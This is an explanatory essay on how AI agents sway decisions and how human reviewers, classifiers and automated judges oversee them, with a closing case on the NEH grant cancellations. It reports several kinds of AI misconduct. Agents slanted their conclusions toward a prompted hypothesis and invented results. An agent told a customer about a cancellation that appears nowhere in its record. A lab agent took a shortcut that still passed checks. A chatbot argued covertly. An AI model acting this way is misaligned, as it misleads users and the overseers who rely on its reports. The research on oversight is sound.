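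An order can also arise without anyone ranking the options. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The customers' agents searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid. Every model showed a severe bias towards the first offer it received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. The order in which messages arrived took the place of a ranking, so a reviewer would find no ranking to examine.

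Results in the simulated market also depended heavily on retrieval. The top models came close to the best possible result for customers, but only under ideal search conditions. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew.

### The same figures in a different memo

After retrieval and ranking, the agent has to write something. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared what agents calculated with what they wrote about it. In one condition, the prompt strongly favoured a verdict that supported the hypothesis, without telling the agent which finding to produce. One agent's estimates barely moved, yet its written conclusions swung almost completely behind the hypothesis. In one run, it stretched its own threshold to count a result with a *p*-value of 0.10 as support. (A *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers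 usually want it below 0.05.)

Checking only that agent's calculations would have revealed almost no errors, but a reader who saw only its conclusion would have come away with a different answer. The prompt pushed much harder than an ordinary memo request. The study examined what agents wrote, not what readers then decided.

The shifts that the prompt caused in one agent also had essentially no correlation with those in another (−0.06 across the study's 193 analytical decisions). Knowing which decisions shifted in one agent therefore wouldn't tell a reviewer where to look in the next.

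Framing can also change the analysis itself. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers but changed what the numbers were said to be about. The agents' analyses differed in the direction of the model's existing beliefs, and logs of their reasoning and tool calls showed that the new framing had changed how some of them worked. Relying on prior beliefs can be sensible, since a surprising claim deserves more scrutiny than an expected one. But the record of a decision rarely includes those beliefs, so the reader can't tell how much they influenced the conclusion.

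Wording also affects later choices. Allouah and colleagues had an AI seller rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers. A single rewrite produced a significant gain in market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent. These gains are much smaller than the position effects, but the product itself hadn't changed.

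People can act on an agent's words without changing their understanding. Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly gave some up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and their finances. The assistant generally suggested spending less. Its advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. A manager could likewise sign a different contract after reading a memo without learning more about packaging.

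### Sound analyses that disagree

A data analysis is a chain of choices about which records to drop, which variables to include, which statistical method to use, and what to conclude. Expert teams who make these choices separately often disagree. In one project, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), which had 150 AI agents analyze the same stock market data, points out that many empirical questions have no single best method.

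Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the football exercise with AI agents. They also had agents test whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that more closely match their ideology. The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and left the rest to the agents. The study used four language models and ran 4,946 analyses.

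A separate AI auditor then read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It rejected about a third, for faults such as invented results or estimates of the wrong quantity, and passed 3,303. The results of the approved analyses still differed. On the television question, some found a positive effect and others a negative one. The researchers traced the differences to ordinary choices, such as how many background variables to include and whether to pool several election years.

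This auditor saw the whole trajectory, while each reviewer in the supplier example saw only one step. But the auditor's job was to judge whether an analysis was valid, and two valid analyses can reach opposite conclusions. Seeing all the steps doesn't help much if nobody compares the answer with the other available answers.

Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. They told other agents to look for support, and the strongest version of the prompt encouraged them to keep trying analyses until one worked. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the sceptical instructions and the strongest version, depending on the dataset.

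The auditor rejected 57 per cent of the runs with the strongest instructions and 21 per cent of those with the sceptical ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. A mild hint in the brief may therefore do little harm, but a request to build the case for something can steer even the analyses that pass review.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) got opposing conclusions across four fields by giving agents different personas. In one test, on an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the gap between human teams of differing ideology. The paper proposes the *m*-value, the probability that a plausible way of analysing the data would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. If agents tried 100 plausible analyses and only 4 produced a claim that extreme, the *m*-value would be about 0.04, and a reader would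 have reason to ask how the author arrived at the reported claim.

Agents disagree less when someone makes the choices in advance. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The results clustered around that team's original estimate. In purchasing, the equivalent would be to tell the agent, before it starts searching, how much extra the company will pay for reliable delivery.

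### An expert who approves every choice

In those analyses, the agents worked alone and the audit came afterwards. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin put a person in charge throughout. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Each practitioner analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it.

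The work involved four analytical decisions and the final recommendation. Each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for its side. Participants didn't know that anyone had assigned it a side.

Participants followed the agent on 86 per cent of the analytical decisions, compared with about 50 per cent expected if they had ignored it. The coin flip changed the chance of picking a given option by 72 percentage points. The four analytical coin flips alone predicted 82 per cent of the final recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 per cent of the time. The prediction result deserves less weight because it comes from an exploratory analysis of a small group.

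Most participants remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. To an investigator interviewing them later, they would sound like competent experts defending views they had thought through.

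The participants' behaviour may have been reasonable, since taking a knowledgeable assistant's suggestion saves time when two methods are equally defensible. But an employer would presumably think it was paying for their judgement on these choices. The trial only compared assistants that leaned in opposite directions, so it doesn't show whether a confident human colleague would have had as much influence.

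None of these experiments runs retrieval, ranking, drafting and framing in sequence with a reviewer at each step. The study by Herdağdelen and colleagues comes closest, since a person could accept or refuse the agent's suggestion at several successive points. But one practitioner handled all of those points, and the decisions concerned statistical method and did not involve searching for options or ranking them. A direct test could randomly assign runs to the sixteen paths of the supplier example, put a different reviewer at each step, and count how often A gets the contract.

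### Damage over successive edits

Drafts usually go through several rounds of changes, and each round can lose something. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured the loss with pairs of edits that should cancel out. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so anything missing or altered counts as damage.

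The researchers had 19 models make ten such round trips (20 edits) in a row on documents from 52 professional fields. On average, the models lost half the content. The three strongest (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) lost about a quarter. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models edited with almost no loss. Giving models basic tools for reading files and running code made the results slightly worse.

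Large, sudden failures accounted for about 80 per cent of the total damage, with small losses making up the rest. In individual runs, models often completed a round trip almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Stronger models had these large failures later and less often, but weren't much better at avoiding small errors.

That makes document damage quite different from the supplier example. A reviewer who compared versions after each edit and caught the few disastrous edits would prevent most of the harm. The original document also gives the reviewer a correct answer to compare with, whereas choosing supplier A isn't an error.

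Some small effects did grow with more edits, though. The models normally received a few irrelevant documents along with the one they had to edit, as happens when a search returns too much. Removing them improved GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after two edits, but by 6.3 points after twenty. A short test of the retrieval step would have made the irrelevant documents look harmless.

Multiplying up the error from one step can overstate the total damage. GPT 5.4 kept 94.3 per cent of the content in the first round trip. If it had lost the same fraction each time, 56 per cent would have been left after ten, but it kept 71.5 per cent. Models released since then probably lose less, given that the GPT family's score rose from 14.7 to 71.5 between two versions 16 months apart.

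### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence that small AI influences don't easily add up comes from a political field experiment with 3,160 people, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot. A third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

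Eight weeks of covert argument, always in the same direction, moved attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Several things could explain this. The covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to arise, and many people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. It also had to be discreet, so it probably couldn't press its case as hard as one that argued openly. The open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

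Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. At work, however, a manager who asks an agent for a recommendation has requested that conversation and has to make a decision at the end of it. The purchasing memo is therefore more like the open conversation than the covert one. So is the advice in the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, where the agent argued its case openly.

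The result is still a reason to doubt that a slight slant in every summary must eventually change what people think. A slant may not change their views if they rarely encounter the subject, hear other views, and never have to act on what they read.

### Why some influences add up

The supplier example shows how much depends on whether the influences share a direction. Supplier A wins if at least three of the four steps take their first option. Suppose something changes the chance of the first option at each step, and the steps are otherwise independent:

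| Chance of the first option at each step | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|
| 50% at all four steps | 31% |
| 60% at all four steps | 48% |
| 60% at two steps, 40% at the other two | 31% |
| 86% at all four steps | 90% |

A push of 10 points at every step raises A's chances by about 16 points if all the pushes favour A, but has no effect if two of them favour B. The last row uses the rate at which the practitioners followed their agent. If the purchasing agent favoured the first option every time, and a reviewer at each step overruled it one time in seven, A would still get nine out of ten contracts.

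Pushes at different steps are likely to go in the same direction when they have a common cause. An instruction to find support for a hypothesis affects every choice in an analysis, which helps explain the large gaps that Bertran and colleagues found. Position effects are less predictable. The order of a list may favour product A in one search and product B in the next, so the effects could partly cancel out over many purchases, unless the order is always the same.

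Influences also add up when they remove options, because nothing then counteracts them. Suppose each of four steps has a 5 per cent chance of dropping supplier B, and no step can restore it. By the end, B is missing from 19 per cent of runs. The people who talked to the covert chatbot, by contrast, could still return to their old opinion.

A later check can undo much of this if it doesn't depend on the earlier steps. In the case where each step has a 60 per cent chance of its first option, suppose a buyer went back to the original bids in half of all purchases and chose A in 31 per cent of those. A's overall share would fall from 48 to 39 per cent, which would remove half of the agent's influence.

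The buyer would have to see the bids before the memo, though. Many of the people screening résumés thought poorly of the recommendations and followed them anyway, so a reviewer's feeling independent isn't good evidence that they are. The buyer would also have to ask which supplier the company should choose. The auditor of the AI analysts was separate from them and read everything they did, but it only checked whether each analysis was sound.

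## What reviewers catch when they approve steps, plans and results

People who use Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its requests to run individual actions, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. Anthropic published both figures in August 2026, when it announced that an automated classifier would replace most of these requests by default. People seem to look harder at plans than at steps, but the figures don't measure whether their decisions were right.

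A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most of the requests probably were. Plans give users more to disagree with than single commands do. A user may send back a sound plan because they prefer another approach, which is easy to do when the agent hasn't built anything yet. The gap between 39 and 3 per cent therefore reflects what people were reviewing as well as how closely they reviewed it.

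Many users had also chosen to see fewer approval requests. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all approval requests.

### One dangerous command

To test attention more directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

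The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89 per cent. The published figures also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier. Human review of this quality would have added very little as a second check, although people who saw only a few doubtful commands might have read them more carefully.

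Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, though people who got through 50 requests may have approved more readily from the start. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers blocked so few dangerous commands, since about five in six approved them even early on.

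The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the owner of a real database might have been more careful. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in an article explaining why it was making that product the default. The article still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

Each tester in the study had to spot one command that was clearly dangerous by itself. The supplier example has no such command. Searching past purchases and sorting suppliers by cost are both harmless, so even a tester with perfect attention would approve them, and so would the classifier.

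### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those under the classifier.

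This comparison covers people's actual work, but nobody assigned users to a mode. People may have kept manual approval for their riskiest jobs, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Ten harmful sessions are 6.3 per cent of 160 flagged sessions but 2.5 per cent of 400, so if the system flagged more harmless sessions under the classifier, a similar gap could appear with no difference in harm.

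### Careful about code, less careful about actions

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, suggests that even people who review an agent's code carefully often approve its actions without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action this way. The figure was 67 per cent among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review may not catch a harmful action, because an action can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

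Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents weren't more cautious either. Of this group, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the others. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. All of these findings are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

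Developers did step in for other reasons. Sixty-five per cent said they intervened when an agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 54 per cent when its approach was wrong or overcomplicated, and only 34 per cent when a command was risky or destructive. People evidently do watch an agent's direction when they know what they want from it. A purchasing director who hasn't yet thought about price and reliability has no such direction in mind, so they wouldn't see a ranking by cost as a mistake.

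*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 30.8 per cent of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step, and that participants tended to supervise the agent less closely as they became more confident in it. One interviewee said that following it too closely made a person "more of a maintainer of AI" than a beneficiary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that approving individual actions is "already showing strain", and reports that Perplexity and Anthropic both regard approval fatigue as a core weakness.

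### When people did better

Step approval sometimes goes better than it did for the 1,053 testers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without software backgrounds a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and a second relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information.

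The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer, even though people wrote the rules calmly before the agent started. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

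At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 participants, who faced 245 overreaching actions in total. About 60 per cent of these went ahead, which implies that people asked to approve every action blocked roughly 60 per cent, far better than 13.6 per cent. The session was short, participants had practised on examples beforehand, and they were judging everyday actions such as sending a message, not shell commands, against a task they had just been given. Step approval seems to work better when the reviewer can tell from the request itself that an action falls outside the task, but none of the four purchasing steps falls outside its task.

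### Editing the plan or watching it run

A plan shows the reviewer all the intended steps in advance, which should make it easier to see what they will add up to. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking a flight. An agent wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent proposed it, some could do both, and some neither. Three of the original plans were sound and three were flawed.

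The share of runs that ended correctly varied a great deal by task:

| Task | No involvement | Correct actions only | Edit plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarm setting (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip planning (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always dropped one of them. Few participants split the step, which would have fixed this. The alarm plan was already correct, but some participants made it worse by editing it. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that conflicted with the request, and participants who could intervene at that point sometimes corrected it.

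People were poor at telling which plans to trust. Of those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79 and 97 per cent trusted each flawed plan to give the right result. Taking part in planning or execution didn't make people's trust more accurate overall, but it made the work more mentally demanding and lowered their confidence.

He and colleagues conclude that involving people in execution brings steadier benefits than involving them in planning. The trip task supports this, but the averages hardly differ, and correcting actions alone did no better than letting the agent run unaided. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model. A current model would presumably write fewer flawed plans, so reviewers would have fewer errors to fix and would more often risk spoiling a plan that was already sound.

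Choosing an itinerary midway through a task resembles choosing a supplier, but the traveller had stated what the trip had to include, so a reviewer could check the agent's choice against the request. The packaging request has no such requirements for the supplier. The agent's plan might read "find suppliers, rank them, draft a memo", and a director could approve it without learning that the agent would rank them by cost.

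Approving a plan also does not ensure that the agent follows it. Several developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done and checked it instead of the code.

Checking partway through a task can save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming actions at intermediate points cut the time to complete a task by 13.5 per cent compared with confirming only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. An early correction keeps the agent from building on a mistake, but only if someone recognises the mistake at that point.

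### Checking finished work

Reviewers of finished work rely heavily on visible signs of trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it had a defect that made automated checks fail, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed, but they often missed silent defects while feeling highly confident.

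Many of them had also run checks, but some used generic tests that couldn't have exposed the problem, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. In earlier interviews, one regular AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". A well-argued memo for supplier A contains no error that could alert its reader in the same way.

Sometimes an agent gets the right result by the wrong method. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe a case from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They observed a team of biologists and computer scientists testing how well agents perform ordinary laboratory tasks. The team ran the agents on prepared tasks and then examined their outputs and logs. Passi and Singh also interviewed people who build and use agents. Their detailed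 cases come from a single laboratory, so they can show how a failure escapes notice but not how often that happens.

One task used video of fruit flies to compare their speed with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group. It used only one fly, but its answer still fell within the accepted range. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the light makes three flies speed up by 2, 5 and 8 millimetres per second. The average is 5, and an agent that used only the second fly would also report 5, but if it used only the first, it would report 2. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had worked.

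That kind of reconstruction can take a lot of work. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The messages totalled 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

A well-chosen check can save a reviewer much of this reading. In another task, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher first looked at a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong. But the plot can look right even when every label is off by one video frame, which happens if the agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one. The researcher could look for such errors because he knew both the insects and the software.

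Passi and Singh argue that to oversee an agent effectively, people need to know what it can do, see what it is doing, control its behaviour and be able to intervene in time. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders concentrated on intervention, adding features such as confirmation requests, and did much less to help users understand what they were confirming. The purchasing signatory has a similar problem, since they can refuse the memo at any time but haven't seen the bids.

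### Whether overseeing agents wears people down

Reviewers have done poorly so far, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect them to get worse with practice. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the work of oversight erodes the abilities it depends on.

Their argument starts from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that when a machine does the routine work, its operator loses practice and is least prepared in the rare cases where the machine needs help. While pursuing their own goal, an agent's user must also approve actions, follow a changing plan and anticipate side effects. Users who face a stream of mostly harmless requests fall back on quick judgements. Approvals given this way can create the responsibility vacuum that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

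Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat user approval as a sign that an agent did well and train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training would favour confident summaries and simple plans, even if no one intended it to. Those summaries and plans would make it still easier to approve without thinking.

This position paper draws on other people's research, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study fits the claim about attention within a session. Showing that people lose skill over months would require following the same reviewers for that long. The feedback loop is a plausible hypothesis that the paper doesn't test.

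Mitchell and colleagues argue that users' adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as they happen. They also doubt that better logs and explanations would be enough, since tired people don't read them closely. Their proposed remedies include having reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, rotating them between tasks, and occasionally planting errors to test whether they are still paying attention. The first would have made the packaging director think about price and reliability before reading a memo in which that choice was already made.

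The argument also points to a problem with replacing routine approvals with a classifier. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then takes over in the middle of a troublesome task, possibly after reviewing nothing for hours.

### Automated judges that see the reply or the steps

Automated reviewers don't get tired, but their results depend on the information and instructions they receive. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested the effect of both on a simulated customer support desk that handles refunds. The written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check eligibility, then either issue the refund or pass the case to a person, and finally reply.

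A script that followed the procedure produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one thing in a correct run and replaying it. Four of the types left the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible. One language model judged all 400 runs twice, once from only the customer's request and the final reply, and once from every step, with instructions to check each one.

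When the judge saw only the reply, it flagged between 34 and 76 per cent of the runs in those four fault types. It could not have detected the faults from the reply, and it flagged the clean originals just as often, because it tended to flag certain kinds of reply. Mohammadi therefore scores a judge by subtracting the share of clean originals it flags from the share of faulty versions it flags. A judge that flags 60 per cent of both scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

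| | Judge sees request and reply | Judge checks every step |
|---|---|---|
| Four fault types that leave the reply unchanged | 0 | 1.00 |
| Agent stops too early | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Reply contains an invented promise | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Share of clean runs flagged | 33% | 0% |

Seeing the steps let the judge catch faults that didn't show in the reply, but it barely helped with invented promises. In one run, the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge checked all six steps, found nothing wrong with them and passed the run. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

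A reviewer with the full record can also miss faults it shows if told to assess something else. When the judge saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its score on the four hidden fault types fell from 1.00 to 0.69.

Checking the final effect is also different from checking the reply. In 125 of the 300 faulty runs, the customer got the wrong refund or the agent never took the required action. A check of the refund and case records would have caught all of these, regardless of the reply. It would have missed the other 175, in which the customer got the correct treatment despite a skipped check, a wrong lookup or a false promise.

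The step-checking judge did less well on mistakes that an agent made by itself. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 cases in place of the script, and a separate rule-based checker found faults in 13. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, and the judge that saw only the reply flagged 11. The reply-only judge also raised far more false alarms, flagging 18 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed, while the step-checking judge flagged 4. The main judge was a small model, and a frontier model might do considerably better.

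When faults are rare, false alarms can make up most of a judge's alarms. If 5 per cent of runs were faulty, only about one in eleven alarms from the judge that saw only the reply would be correct. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent, at which nearly half of its alarms would be false.

Seeing later steps can also change how a judge rates earlier ones. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had automated judges score each action in a run, first with only what came before it and then with more of what followed. When the judges saw the whole run, actions moved an average of 3.3 places in the ranking. In one household task that involved heating a mug, a judge first gave 0.79 to putting the mug down too early and only 0.23 to going to the microwave. After seeing the rest of the run, it gave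 more credit to the steps that made the heating possible.

A reviewer who approves steps as they happen doesn't have that hindsight. In the mug task, hindsight helped because the goal was fixed and the later steps showed what had helped reach it. But in the purchasing run, a judge who reads as far as the memo will find a good case for supplier A, and may conclude that sorting by cost was the right choice.

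## Two documented cases: cancelled grants and asylum claims

Two government programmes have left enough records to trace the steps from the first search to the final decision. In the United States, officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants in April 2025, after using ChatGPT to label many of them. In the United Kingdom, Home Office officials decide asylum claims with the help of two AI tools, one that summarises interviews and one that searches and summarises country policy. In both cases, people chose what to do next and the models only supplied text, so neither involves an autonomous agent.

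### How a short description became a reason to cancel

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for scholarship, archives, documentaries and similar work. Experts and the agency's council assess each application before the chair makes an award. In an opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026), Judge Colleen McMahon used sworn testimony and internal spreadsheets to trace how the agency's grants were cancelled.

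In early 2025, presidential orders required agencies to identify grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice or "gender ideology". NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded under President Biden and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Michael McDonald, then the acting chair, testified that the aim was to find grants for possible termination, but a rating did not by itself cancel a grant.

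On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the agency's leaders. They were on a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the new administration had set up to cut spending, and neither had any experience of grant-making or the humanities. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot", and had a spreadsheet with categories such as "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The agency sent them the staff ratings the next day, and they added grants of their own choosing.

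Cavanaugh testified that they looked at a short description of each project, the size of the grant, and whether any money was still outstanding. They didn't read the applications, the agency's reviews of them or the projects' websites. So nothing specialists had written about a project's merits affected what Fox and Cavanaugh did next.

Fox then went through the grants that staff had rated "not applicable", looking for more to terminate. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked whether it related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no, include an explanation, and stay under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

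One of the projects aimed to recover damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses. ChatGPT labelled it DEI because it concerned Jewish thought. It gave the same label to a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to change their building codes, with an explanation that mentioned waste management and ended in "#DEI". It also applied the label to a study of the Chinese government's persecution of the Uyghurs and a book about American women in Paris.

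Fox merged these answers with the staff ratings to produce lists showing a yes or no and a short "DEI Rationale" for each grant. McDonald received the lists without knowing that a chatbot had written any of the rationales, and later testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for the job. When lawyers showed him specific entries, he conceded that some of the rationales were inadequate or made no sense.

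### Screens that could only add grants

A staff rating of "not applicable" didn't protect a project, because that rating led Fox to ask ChatGPT about it. A keyword search, a staff rating or a chatbot answer could each put a grant on the list, even if one of the others had been favourable.

Errors build up quickly under that arrangement. In a hypothetical case, three independent screens each wrongly flag one unrelated project in ten, and one flag is enough to put a project on the list. The list would then include 27 per cent of unrelated projects (1 − 0.9³), but someone who checked only one screen would find an error rate of 10 per cent among them.

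The wording of the question probably made things worse, because most work in the humanities relates in some way to history, culture or identity, and a literal reading of "at all" would justify a yes for much of it. Judge McMahon suggested another explanation, that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. That is a guess about the model's behaviour, but it would help explain the answer about plastics, which even a very broad idea of DEI doesn't cover.

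### Who held the authority

According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), McDonald did object, in an email to Fox and Cavanaugh the morning before the terminations began. He wrote that for many of the grants there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding" and recommended letting them continue, but he also wrote that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation, drafted the termination letters themselves and sent them from an unofficial email address. By 3 April, 22 days after the first meeting, 97 per cent of the agency's active grants had been terminated.

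The memorandum is one side's account, but McMahon also concluded that the DOGE team had made the decisions. She wrote that McDonald, although formally the acting chair, was "not the person who decided which NEH grants would be terminated".

The government also argued that any classification of grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT, not by the government. PBS's *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* reports that McMahon rejected this argument, called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that using it did not excuse the government. The facts support that reasoning, since Fox picked the tool, wrote the question and put the answers into the lists used for termination. A bad answer from ChatGPT couldn't cancel a grant until someone chose to rely on it. Separate tests determine whether a preparatory score can itself count as a legal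 decision.

McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations were unconstitutional and unlawful. The government appealed on 6 July, and the appeal is before the Second Circuit, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The government must comply with the ruling during the appeal, and grantees have been applying to get their grants back, according to ACLS, the learned societies' council that brought one of the two lawsuits.

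### When "nobody decided" is wrong

From the start, two people were looking for grants to cancel. They overrode the objections of the person with formal authority and sent out the letters, so they were responsible for the outcome. Someone who had seen only the paperwork might still have called this a case of decision accretion, because staff supplied ratings, a chatbot supplied reasons, a spreadsheet combined them, and an acting chair received the result. Everyone involved could have said that someone else was responsible, as the officials in Weiss's interviews did.

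This is a serious objection to the claim that nobody chose an outcome. People with a goal can use a long process to hide their role, and the government's argument about ChatGPT is an example of how they might try. It took depositions, emails and internal spreadsheets to establish who had been in charge. Before concluding that nobody decided, an investigator should check whether somebody wanted the result in advance and had the power to overrule those who didn't.

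The individual steps still matter even when we know who is responsible. Fox and Cavanaugh decided to cancel a large number of grants, but they never weighed the project on the Moses texts against the reasons for funding it. They went through 1,400 grants in 22 days, or about 64 a day, far too many for two people to read the applications. In Romanchuk and Bondar's terms, they had effective authority over each cancellation without the capacity to understand it. But nobody else imposed this workload on them, and they chose to work from the short descriptions, so they are responsible for not understanding what they cancelled.

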